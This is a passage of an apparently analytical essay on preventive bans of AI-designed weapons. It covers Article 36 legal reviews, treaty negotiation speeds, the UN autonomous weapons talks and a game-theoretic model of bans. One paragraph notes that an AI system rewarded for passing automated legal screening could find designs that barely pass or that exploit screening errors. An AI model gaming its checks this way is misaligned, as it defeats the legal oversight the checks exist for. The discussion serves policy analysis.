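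The clause is more useful for the self-replicating machine. If the machine could spread across a continent and kill people, few governments could credibly deny that its destructive effect was comparable to that of a germ weapon. Governments would no longer have to argue over whether something made of metal is "biological". The problem of evidence would remain, but biologists and engineers could at least use a small, contained sample to estimate how fast the machine multiplies.

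### A general ban with a technical body

Pairing the clause with a standing body that rules on new cases could improve it. The treaty would ban future weapons of comparable effect and define "comparable", for example by the number of unprotected people one use could be expected to kill, the area affected, and whether the user could stop the effect once it began. Any party could refer an invention to the body. Its scientists would assess the evidence, and their ruling would bind the parties after a fixed period, without ratification, as changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists do.

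International drug control already works somewhat like this. Chemists keep inventing drugs that no treaty names. Under the 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, the World Health Organization assesses a new substance, and a commission of governments can then place it under control by a two-thirds vote. The older convention on narcotic drugs also allows provisional controls during the assessment. A weapons treaty could similarly require a party to suspend testing of a device until the body had ruled on it.

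Such a body would answer part of the Western objection. The promise would be less vague because the parties would know who decides and by what criteria. An inventor could no longer settle a disagreement by announcing its own interpretation. The body could also propose verification for each weapon after identifying it, so the general ban would not have to wait until verification was worked out.

The comparison with drugs is weaker on consent. Governments accept outside rulings on drugs because they mostly want to control drugs anyway. A military power would be reluctant to let foreign scientists and a majority of other states decide whether it may keep an important weapon. It might refuse to join without a veto or the right to reject any ruling. Either concession would let the states most likely to invent a dangerous weapon exempt themselves from a ban on it.

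Fixed criteria would also invite evasion. If the treaty set the threshold at 10,000 expected deaths from one use, a designer could aim for 9,000 and build several devices. An AI system could search for designs just below the limit. The body could keep its criteria flexible to prevent this, but the clause would then be open to the earlier complaint about vagueness.

Secrecy is another problem, because the body would need details that could help others copy the weapon. Every government would learn from even a short public ruling that the effect works and is worth pursuing. The body could deliberate in private and publish only its decision, but states would then have to trust its judgment of a weapon they had never seen, without being able to check the reasoning.

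Above all, somebody would first have to refer the device. Drug agencies learn about new substances from police seizures and hospital patients. A secret weapons programme produces neither, so rival governments would depend on spies, defectors or a visible test. Until one of these revealed the device, only officials of the government building it could ask whether it was lawful.

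## National legal reviews of new weapons

Most countries already have a duty to check whether a new weapon is lawful, a process known as legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Because each state reviews its own weapons, the duty applies even if rivals don't know about the weapon and negotiators haven't agreed a new treaty.

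### Who must review, and what

According to the ICRC's *Status of the Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2024), 174 states were party to Additional Protocol I in June 2024, including China, Russia, Britain and France. India, Pakistan, Israel and the United States are not parties. Israel and the United States still review new weapons, and the United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. Buchan (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that neither country accepts Article 36 of the protocol as binding on it. The United States reviews weapons as a matter of policy, which it could change without violating the article.

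Some lawyers argue that Article 36 has become customary law and so binds every state. Buchan objects that most parties probably do not comply with the article, and that the practice of states outside the protocol, which counts heavily in establishing custom, gives the claim little support. He finds a firmer basis for a universal duty of review in the Geneva Conventions, which oblige all states to respect humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it. In his view, this obligation requires states to review a weapon before it enters service, but not while they are studying or developing it. A state outside the protocol may therefore have no duty to review a weapon until it is ready.

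Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects, and some governments include software that only damages data. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as a program that picks out targets. A method is the general way a force uses its weapons, such as bombing from high altitude. None of these has to be physical. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that AI systems fall within weapons law because that law is based on effects.

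A weapon can be "new" even if other armies have had it for decades, because the article also applies when a state acquires a weapon for the first time. Under Buchan's test, an existing weapon becomes new again if its owner makes a material change to it. Software that defends a network needs a fresh review if programmers alter it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. This could leave a gap if AI systems produce a long series of improvements, each too minor to require a review, that together result in a weapon very different from the one lawyers approved.

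### From study to adoption

The article applies at four stages.

| Stage | What requires a review |
|---|---|
| Study | A state, or a company or university working for it, begins research on a weapon |
| Development | Designers work the idea into a prototype and test it |
| Acquisition | A state buys or otherwise obtains a weapon from someone else |
| Adoption | Armed forces prepare to put the weapon into service |

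Buchan thinks a review at the study stage can be fairly light, with closer scrutiny once development begins. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) recommends reviewing a weapon when it is conceived, again as it is built and tested, and in any case before anyone signs a production contract. This is partly because a government can waste years of spending on a weapon it isn't allowed to use. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and can't rely on the seller's opinion.

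Article 36 applies less clearly to private research. If a company develops a weapon at its own expense, Buchan thinks "study" begins only when the state examines the weapon, for example to decide on an export licence. A company with a capable AI system could therefore produce a great many designs before Article 36 required any official to examine one.

### How a review proceeds

Article 36 does not prescribe a method, but Lawand and colleagues set out a sequence that Buchan largely follows.

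The reviewers begin with a description of how the weapon does damage, what targets it is for, and how the armed forces expect to use it. They also need evidence about its accuracy, its failure rate, the area it affects, and what it does to human bodies and the environment. Lawand and colleagues say reviewers should be able to order tests if they don't have enough evidence. US Army regulations, for example, require developers to conduct wound studies when the Army's lawyers ask for them.

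Reviewers next look for a specific ban, in a treaty the state has joined or in customary international law. The unlisted chemical would normally fail at this step because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers it.

If no specific ban applies, the reviewers apply the general rules of humanitarian law. Many states apply the rule against unnecessary suffering by weighing the injury against the military advantage, and some also ask whether a less harmful weapon would achieve the same purpose. A weapon breaks the rule against indiscriminate weapons if a force cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The protocol's rule on environmental damage also applies at this step.

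Lawand and colleagues add the Martens clause as a last test, for weapons that no existing rule covers. The reviewers can then approve the weapon, reject it, ask for design changes, or approve it with conditions that go into the army's operating procedures. An incendiary weapon might pass on condition that soldiers use it only against structures and vehicles with nobody nearby. If the reviewers find a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, Lawand and colleagues think the law requires the state to stop developing or acquiring it.

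Reviewers judge only the weapon's normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon.

### Unforeseen weapons and the general rules

The general rules allow a review to deal with a weapon that no drafter imagined. Scientists invented nuclear weapons, for example, after most of these rules existed, and the conferences that produced the 1949 and 1977 treaties deliberately left them aside. The International Court of Justice still applied the rules to them in its 1996 opinion. By the same reasoning, a state could not exempt the new-effect device just because its mechanism was new.

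Reviewers would not need a name for that mechanism either. For weapons that injure people in unfamiliar ways, Lawand and colleagues suggest also asking whether anyone has gathered all the relevant scientific evidence, and how many victims would die on the battlefield and how many later in hospital. Reviewers would also ask whether the injury would permanently change victims' bodies or minds, and whether ordinary doctors could recognise and treat it. A device that left soldiers with an agonising and untreatable condition would be hard to justify, however it worked. The rule has no minimum number of deaths, so it would apply to the rifle-sized device that the Soviet catch-all clause would have missed.

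The self-replicating machine would probably do worse in a review. If its owner could not stop it from spreading, its effects would have no limit, and the reviewers should reject it as indiscriminate without having to decide whether it was "biological". The owner's best defence would be a reliable way to shut the machine down, which the reviewers could ask to see tested.

But the 1996 opinion also shows how uncertain the general rules can be. The Court concluded that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that part, and the president's casting vote decided it. A ministry lawyer reviewing a new weapon is unlikely to be stricter than the Court, because the lawyer would have only a few laboratory results, compared with the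 judges' half a century of evidence, and would be advising a government that badly wants the weapon.

States and lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does, so it does not settle such doubts. Lawand and colleagues treat it as an independent standard, under which a weapon is unlawful if it is in itself contrary to the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. Two judges who dissented in 1996 held a similar view. Buchan thinks that state practice does not support this view and that the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules. The United States told a 2015 meeting on autonomous weapons that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, "much less a weapon that does not currently exist". If the narrower reading is right, the clause adds little once a new device has passed the other tests. Even on the broader reading, the public can hardly have a view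 about a weapon that its government keeps secret.

### Old law, secret findings and few reviewers

A review applies existing law and cannot create a ban. In 1988, for example, a memorandum by the US Army's Judge Advocate General concluded that using lasers against soldiers would not cause unnecessary suffering and was therefore lawful. That review took place early, as it should, but states did not adopt the protocol banning blinding lasers until seven years later. Britain and Norway tell their reviewers to consider likely changes in the law as well, mainly to avoid buying something they may soon have to give up, but this helps only if reviewers can already foresee a ban.

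Other states usually cannot check the result of a weapons review. Buchan notes that governments tend to review weapons in secret and keep the findings confidential, which makes some observers doubt that the reviews are rigorous or happen at all. Parties may ask one another about their procedures, but none has to share its conclusions. Practice varies, though, and when Lawand and colleagues wrote their guide, the United States did not classify most of its review reports. Reviewers generally work for the defence ministry that wants the weapon, and no international body hears appeals. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, told Computer Weekly that states may apply different standards, so one could approve a technology that another would reject.

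Most parties to the protocol may not conduct reviews. The usual estimate is that fewer than 20 countries are known to do so. Even if 20 did and all were parties, they would be only about one party in nine. Buchan repeats the estimate in 2026, but it comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), so it is at least seven years old. It may also be too low, since a state could review its weapons without telling anyone.

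One reason is cost. SIPRI points out that reviewing weapons with autonomous features takes complex tests and considerable money, and it recommends that states share information to reduce the burden. Countries that do conduct reviews include the United States, Britain, France and Israel, so the duty has some effect on major weapons developers, though less on a small state that buys its weapons abroad and has nobody to test them.

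### The drone swarm under review

The drone swarm clearly needs a review. Its coordinating software selects the targets, so the drones and software together form a weapon system. Buchan also gives the deployment of AI-enabled swarms as an example of a method of warfare, but the United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, not methods as such. If its forces bought small drones that lawyers had already approved and later decided to release them by the million, they might not need another review unless the change involved new software or hardware.

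No treaty specifically bans a swarm of drones that carry explosives. A drone that landed and waited for someone to approach might count as an anti-personnel mine, which the 1997 mine ban forbids its parties to use, but a designer could avoid that by keeping the drones in the air. The rule on unnecessary suffering would not prohibit the swarm either, since a small explosive charge injures people much as a bullet or grenade does.

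Whether the swarm breaks the remaining rule, on indiscriminate weapons, depends on its accuracy and where it operates. If a million drones each attacked one person and one in a thousand identified the wrong target, they would attack a thousand people by mistake. Those mistakes could kill hundreds of civilians in a city but might harm none in a desert that is empty except for an enemy column. Since the swarm has at least one lawful use, many reviewers would approve it with conditions, such as keeping it away from populated areas, limiting how long it operates, and giving an operator the means to recall it. Buchan describes a similar solution for an armed robot vehicle that can tell soldiers from civilians at low speed in good weather but not at high speed on rough ground.

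Stricter reviewers might reject a drone swarm. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), commanders must make sure in advance that every strike an autonomous weapon could carry out would be lawful, for the whole area and period in which it is active. The ICRC also argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand or predict what it will do. A swarm could fail review for this reason even if each drone were predictable alone, because the drones react to one another.

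Neither approach addresses the swarm's main danger, which is that a state could build enough drones to attack an entire population. Such an attack would obviously be illegal, but reviewers assess expected use, and the government would tell them it expected to fight an army. The general rules don't limit how many lawful weapons a state may own, so reviewers could approve the swarm despite this danger. A treaty could cap the number of drones if states agreed to one.

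### Weapons that contain AI and weapons that AI designs

Recent work on AI and legal reviews mostly concerns weapons that contain AI. Buchan identifies four difficulties. Developers may not be able to explain why a system acts as it does, so good test results could be partly luck. Engineers may have trained the system on poor or biased data. The system may keep learning after it is approved and start to behave differently. An enemy may tamper with it, or disguise a school bus so that the system takes it for a military vehicle. Buchan wants technical experts to satisfy reviewers on these points, and thinks reviewers should restrict or reject the weapon if the experts can't.

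States also have to decide how often to repeat the review of a system that learns. Australia's 2024 guidance extends reviews of autonomous weapons from inception through service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look to cyber weapons for guidance, because lawyers have already had to decide when changes to such software call for another review. The ICRC wants states to go beyond reviews and negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

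A weapon designed by AI may contain no AI. It could be an artillery shell with an unusual shape. Article 36 applies regardless of who designed a weapon, and reviewers can fire the shell and measure its effects without knowing how the AI system arrived at the design. The law therefore covers such weapons, but the number of them to review is a problem.

Suppose a defence ministry asks an AI system for new ways to stop armoured vehicles, and within a week the system generates 10,000 candidate designs. If each one is a new weapon under study, a lawyer spending one working day on each would need about 40 years to review them all. The ministry could wait until its engineers chose a design to build, but the review would then start only at the development stage, and the article also lists study.

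It makes more sense to say the study begins when the ministry commissions the search. The first review would examine the instructions given to the AI system, including the targets, the permitted kinds of harm and the expected use. Norway's procedure is already similar, since the first review normally takes place in the concept phase, when officials define what they need and why. A fuller review would follow for each design the engineers selected.

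The weakness of this solution is that an AI system may return something the instructions did not cover. A search for ways to disable engines could turn up an effect that also injures the drivers. The ministry would need to require anyone who notices a new way of causing harm to report it to the reviewers at once, whether or not the engineers want to build the device.

Software could do some of the reviewing while an AI system searches for designs. It could discard designs that poison people or leave fragments that X-rays can't detect, and estimate the affected area and failure rate of the rest. Early screening would be essential for chemical and biological weapons, because the conventions ban development itself and a state could break them before its lawyers saw a finished design. Software is much less suited to judging unnecessary suffering, which requires someone to weigh an injury against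 a military advantage.

Automatic screening carries risks. If the AI system receives a better score for designs that pass, it will tend to find designs that barely pass, or that exploit errors in the screening software. Keeping the rejected designs is also risky, because they would form a catalogue of illegal weapons, some of which might work. Article 36 requires the state to determine whether using a weapon would be lawful, but does not require anyone to delete the design.

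## How long bans take, and how fast weapons research might go

If a legal review finds no rule against a new weapon, states have to write one to ban it. The table shows how long eight such efforts took, to the nearest quarter of a year. Timing starts with the continuous official talks that produced the final text, so it leaves out earlier campaigns, general debates and abandoned drafts.

| Treaty | Talks began | Text agreed | Entered into force | Years to text | Years to force |
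|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | July 1966 | December 1966 | October 1967 | ½ | 1¼ |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | December 1971 | March 1975 | 2½ | 5¾ |
| Environmental modification convention | August 1975 | December 1976 | October 1978 | 1¼ | 3 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | 12½ | 17 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | January 1994 | September 1996 | Not in force | 2½ | – |
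| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons | 1994 | October 1995 | July 1998 | about 1½ | about 4 |
| Mine Ban Convention | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 1 | 2½ |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | February 2007 | May 2008 | August 2010 | 1¼ | 3½ |

By this count, negotiators finished seven of the eight texts within two and a half years. The treaties now in force took a median of three and a half years from first talks to taking effect.

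Choosing a different starting date would change the result a great deal. The disarmament conference in Geneva put chemical weapons on its agenda in 1968, 24 years before it agreed on a text, but it did not give its working group a full mandate to negotiate until 1984. Diplomats first held talks on ending nuclear tests in 1958, 38 years before the comprehensive treaty. Those talks led to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, after three governments settled the final text in Moscow in less than two weeks.

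The short durations therefore mostly measure the last phase, when governments have already decided that they want a treaty. For a weapon nobody foresaw, the earlier phase matters just as much, because somebody has to notice the weapon and persuade governments to care about it. The table also leaves out talks that produced no text, such as the negotiations on radiological weapons, which ran for 13 years.

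Some of the speed came from leaving reluctant states out. The governments behind the landmine and cluster munition conventions abandoned the usual forums, where a single state can block a decision, and negotiated among themselves. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The comprehensive test ban, by contrast, cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years after its adoption, nine of those ratifications are still missing, including Russia's, which it withdrew in 2023.

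### Fewer new treaties

Most of these examples are decades old, and states have since made fewer new multilateral treaties. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) counted between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. A wider count that included amendments, protocols and annexes also fell, from 109 in the 1990s to 77 in the 2000s, so states had not simply switched to updating old treaties.

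They also reported no new treaties at all for 2011 to 2013. That can't be right for all of 2013, because the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April and made the Secretary-General its depositary. Treaty-making has slowed but not stopped, since states have completed other large treaties after that, including a 2017 ban on nuclear weapons that no nuclear-armed state has joined.

A fall in the number of treaties does not prove that each one takes longer. Pauwelyn and colleagues think the number fell partly because many subjects already have a treaty. Governments have also come to prefer informal arrangements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which exporting countries coordinate their controls on conventional arms. Governments can revise such arrangements without parliamentary ratification.

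Recent news from arms control is worse. Shaw and colleagues note that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document, and negotiators had already removed every reference to AI from the draft.

Shaw and colleagues' own answer is an informal process that brings together AI developers, governments and weapons experts. More than 100 experts attended the first conference in California in April 2026. The organisers then released seven principles, including human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and planned a second conference for April 2027. Because nobody has to ratify the results, a process like this can move faster than a treaty review, but its results are not binding.

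### The autonomous weapons talks

The best current example of an attempted preventive ban concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty that includes the blinding laser protocol, agreed to discuss these weapons. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then a formal group of government experts took over.

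Ten years after that first decision, the group still had no mandate to negotiate. In 2023 the parties asked it to spend until 2026 considering what an instrument might contain. The three-day meeting that made this decision lost more than a day because Russia blocked the rules of procedure, according to a campaigners' account, Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* recorded that the parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and set dates for the next year's sessions.

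Those sessions went better. In March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Agreeing on a definition had taken them 12 years, and engineers were building the technology throughout that time.

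The General Assembly has put pressure on the talks with annual resolutions. The first, in 2023, asked mainly for states' views and a report. The Assembly's First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Support has held up even though the committee's latest resolution, of 29 October 2026, goes much further and calls for negotiations. It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

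The opponents changed, however, after 2023, when they were Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against in 2026. China abstained both times. The full Assembly usually votes again some weeks after the committee. Its last recorded vote on the subject, on 1 December 2025, was 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

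The Convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' work. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. About 100 countries wanted those rules to be binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The conference decides by consensus among 128 parties, so the majority could not outvote those three.

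Talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November, following hours of argument over a few words. Some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the parties agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. But the Brazilian ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

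If the experts recommend a protocol and states adopt it at the end of 2028, it would bind its first parties in the second half of 2031, assuming it takes as long to enter into force as the blinding laser protocol did. That would be 17 years after the first expert meeting. The protocol would hardly be preventive, because weapons with considerable autonomy are already in use in Ukraine and elsewhere.

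By November the delegates had the definition and a draft to work from, but they disagreed about whether the result should be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text, according to Excélsior, while the ICRC and campaign groups wanted the work done in one year. The late definition is some evidence that the difficulty of the subject also contributed to the delay.

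### What a faster pace would do to these durations

If weapons research runs *a* times faster than it used to, a negotiation that lasts *T* years spans *a* × *T* years of progress at the old pace. The autonomous weapons talks have lasted 12 years. At the tenfold speed that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider possible, talks of the same length would span 120 years of progress at the old pace.

| Length of talks | Twice the old pace | Ten times the old pace |
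|---|---|---|
| 3½ years (median treaty, to entry into force) | 7 years of progress | 35 years of progress |
| 12 years (autonomous weapons, 2014–2026) | 24 years of progress | 120 years of progress |
| 17 years (Chemical Weapons Convention) | 34 years of progress | 170 years of progress |

If diplomats had started work in 1906 and finished today, 120 years later, they would have begun before anyone had built a tank, a nerve agent, a ballistic missile or a nuclear weapon.

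The formula assumes that *a* stays constant. If research sped up gradually, we would have to add up the pace year by year. If *a* rose steadily from 1 to 10 during 12 years of talks, its average would be 5.5 and the talks would span 66 years of progress. Most of that progress would come near the end, so a ban agreed in the first few years would miss much less.

By the same formula, if weapons research moved ten times faster, a ban would have to go from first talks to entry into force in about four months for the damage to be no greater than it was for the median treaty at the old pace. The Outer Space Treaty took longer than that, even though both superpowers had accepted its central rule in a General Assembly resolution three years before it was signed.

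A year of progress is a poor unit here, though, because most inventions don't need a new ban. Going by the inventory discussed earlier, the past century of weapons research produced only one or two new weapon classes. If the old rate was two per century, research moving ten times as fast would produce about one every five years, or two or three during 12 years of talks. Negotiators could perhaps manage that if they worked on several bans at once. The estimate is very rough because the sample is tiny.

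### Design speed and fielding speed

The comparison also covers only research, which is just one part of weapons development. A preventive ban has to be in place before armed forces field the weapon. Once they have a design, they still have to test the weapon, produce it and train people to use it, and AI may speed up those steps much less than research.

A hypothetical weapon might need five years of design and ten years of other work. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the total falls from 15 years to 10½, so the weapon arrives only about 1.4 times faster. Negotiators who started as soon as the design existed would still have ten years, enough time for every treaty in the table except the chemical convention and the test ban.

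They could rarely start that early, because governments keep designs secret. If other states learned of the weapon only from a test halfway through those ten years, they would have five years left. The lag would also be much shorter for the unlisted chemical than for the drone swarm, whose factories take time to build and are hard to hide.

A long lag delays the first new weapon but does not necessarily slow the arrival of later ones. If a ministry could test many designs in parallel, new weapons would start arriving ten years later and then continue at the faster rate. If it had only one suitable test range, that range would limit the rate, and more designs would make little difference. So the number of weapons negotiators must deal with depends partly on how quickly testing and production capacity grow.

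Estimates of *a* vary widely. If *a* for weapons research were only 1.9, as METR estimated for AI research inside Anthropic, 12 years of talks would span about 23 years of progress, which would be difficult for diplomats but not hopeless. Nobody has measured *a* for weapons research, and the people best placed to do so work in secret.

### Amendment by silence and technical annexes

States can make binding rules in several ways that are faster than negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. One is to put the general ban in a treaty's main text and the details in an annex that the parties can change by a simpler procedure. States often combine this with amendment by silence, under which a change binds every party that doesn't object by a deadline.

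Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a change to the lists of chemicals that the Executive Council recommends is adopted unless a party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the full conference of the parties decides. The novichok entries took legal effect 27 months after the Salisbury attack, with disagreements along the way. If weapons research moved ten times faster, those 27 months would contain more than 22 years of progress at the current pace, so even this procedure could fall behind if designers produced new agents steadily.

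Under the main convention on safety at sea, technical amendments take effect on a set date unless a large enough share of the parties objects. Governments have used this procedure regularly. After the September 2001 attacks, they used it to impose a new security code on ships and ports. They adopted the code in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004.

But annexes usually cannot widen a ban. In the chemical convention, the quick procedure applies only to administrative and technical matters. Similarly, under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, parties can speed up the phase-out of a gas they already control by a vote that binds everyone, but to add a new gas they need an amendment that each state must ratify. An annex would therefore work for the unlisted chemical, which already falls under a general ban, but it would not help with the new-effect device unless states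 had first agreed on a general ban that covered it.

### Provisional application

States can also apply a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or they otherwise agree to it. This removes the wait for ratifications, which lasted longer than the drafting for most of the treaties in the table.

Syria is the most dramatic example. After a nerve agent attack near Damascus in August 2013, the government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in mid-September and promised to apply it at once, a month before it became binding. Inspectors arrived on 1 October. By the following June, Syria had shipped out the last of the chemicals it had declared. But it had not declared everything, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons again.

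Syria agreed under the threat of American air strikes, so the case is weak evidence of how fast a government would move without such pressure. A state can also normally end provisional application of a treaty by announcing that it does not intend to join.

The comprehensive test ban shows that parts of a treaty can work before it enters into force. Its signatories set up an organisation to build the planned network of monitoring stations, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But the signatories can't demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

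### Orders from the Security Council

The fastest route is a binding UN Security Council resolution, which needs no ratification. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can impose obligations on all member states that apply as soon as it adopts them. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, it ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

Resolution 1540 did something similar for weapons. President George W. Bush proposed it in September 2003, and the Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004. It requires all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to make or obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. Many states have passed laws as a result, including some that had never joined the relevant treaties. Enforcement is uneven.

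The resolution does not restrict what governments themselves develop, which probably made unanimity possible. It also names the same three types of weapon, so it wouldn't cover the new-effect device. The Council could pass a broader resolution quickly if its members agreed. But a resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, which are among the states most likely to have a new weapon they want to keep. Most other governments have no vote, and several objected in 2004 to the Council acting as a world legislature. The Council's speed is therefore most useful against weapons that all five permanent members fear others will acquire.

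### AI assistance for negotiators

If AI speeds up weapons research, it might speed up diplomacy too. AI systems could translate proposals, check drafts against existing treaties, and look for wording that satisfies several delegations. They could also search drafts for loopholes before weapons designers do, which would be particularly useful for a ban on future inventions. Small countries might gain the most, since many can't afford specialists for every negotiation.

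Using AI to speed up treaty negotiations has no track record comparable to those of the other methods, and no arms treaty is known to have been concluded faster because of it. The gain also depends on which part of the work is slow. Suppose a negotiation takes 12 years, with eight spent on drafting and technical study and four spent waiting for governments to decide. Doing the drafting and study ten times faster would cut the total to just under five years, and no further speedup in that work could bring it below four.

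The Geneva talks suggest that political disagreement can account for much of the delay. A better drafting tool might have produced the definition of autonomous weapons years earlier, but it would not have changed the American or Russian view of a binding treaty. Governments might even use the same tools to find more objections. AI advice could shorten the political delay only if it changed how much leaders valued a ban, for example by convincing them that a rival would soon have the weapon too.

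## Whether states would give up weapons they have not seen

Even the fastest treaty process works only if governments want a treaty. Experts disagree about whether governments would give up weapons that nobody has invented yet, and both sides base their arguments on the fact that nobody knows what those weapons will be.

### Equal chances and the leader's advantage

Some people expect this ignorance to make a ban easier. Their reasoning, which one might call the equal-chances argument, has four premises.

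1. A government judges a ban by comparing what it would gain from having the weapon with what it would lose if a rival had it.
2. Before anyone has invented the weapon, no government knows who will have it first.
3. A government in that position should treat a rival's success as no less likely than its own, so its expected gains and losses roughly cancel.
4. What remains is the cost that everyone bears whoever wins, such as the expense of the race and the danger that somebody uses the weapon.

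Therefore all governments should prefer a common ban, provided they agree on it before the weapon appears. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to think about justice when he asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society.

Others expect ignorance to make a ban harder. Their reasoning, the leader's argument, also has four premises.

1. Governments may not know which weapons will appear, but they have a fair idea of who has the best AI systems.
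2. The leading state expects to be first with most inventions, so a ban on all of them would cost it more than it gained.
3. A state that waits can still agree to a ban once it knows what the weapon does, while a state that signs early may give up something it would have wanted to keep.
4. Harm that people have seen moves governments more than harm they have to imagine, and nobody has seen what these weapons do.

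Therefore the leader will refuse, and a ban without the leader would not restrain the state most likely to invent something.

The arguments conflict mainly over who is likely to invent the weapon. The equal-chances argument requires that states know neither what the weapon will be nor who will invent it, and they could be ignorant of the first without being ignorant of the second. The premise about waiting is also weaker than it looks because, as Soviet diplomats argued in the 1970s, existing weapons have defenders.

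### A two-state example

Suppose that states A and B both expect one new weapon. The state that gets it first gains 10 points and the other loses 10. Whoever wins, each also loses 4 points for the expense of the race and the risk of war or accident. If both obey a ban, each stays at zero.

If *p* is the chance that A gets the weapon first, A's expected result without a ban is:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) − 4 = 20*p* − 14

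A prefers the ban whenever this is below zero, which means whenever *p* is below 70%.

| Chance that A is first | A's expected result without a ban | B's expected result without a ban | Who prefers a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −4 | Both |
| 60% | −2 | −6 | Both |
| 70% | 0 | −8 | B, while A is indifferent |
| 80% | 2 | −10 | B only |
| 90% | 4 | −12 | B only |

The equal-chances argument holds when the chances are even. It also holds when A has a modest lead, because the shared loss still outweighs A's advantage. If A's chance is above 70%, A does better without a ban, and the leader's argument applies instead.

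The two results always add up to −8, so the states together lose from the race however far ahead A is. In principle B could compensate A for signing, for example by offering trade concessions or accepting limits on some other weapon. At 80%, A would need at least 2 points and B would give up to 10. But the two sides would have to agree on how much compensation A should get for giving up a weapon neither can describe, and B would have to trust A to keep its promise after receiving it.

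Governments also act on their own estimates, which may conflict. If A and B each estimate their own chance of winning the race at 75%, each expects to gain a point from it, and neither signs. Two overconfident rivals can therefore block a ban that would benefit both.

The result depends heavily on the kind of weapon. If the shared loss were 10 points instead of 4, A would prefer a ban even with a 90% chance of being first. The self-replicating agent might cause a shared loss that large, since the state that invented it could not count on keeping it away from its own people. A drone swarm is less likely to, because its owner could probably control it.

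Whether a state would accept a ban also depends on how much it could gain or lose without one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people) would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so a state far ahead in technology still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If that cut the gain and the loss in the example from 10 points to 4, A would prefer a ban unless it was certain to win. This would make a ban more attractive only if leaders believed Fearon's argument, and only between states with nuclear weapons.

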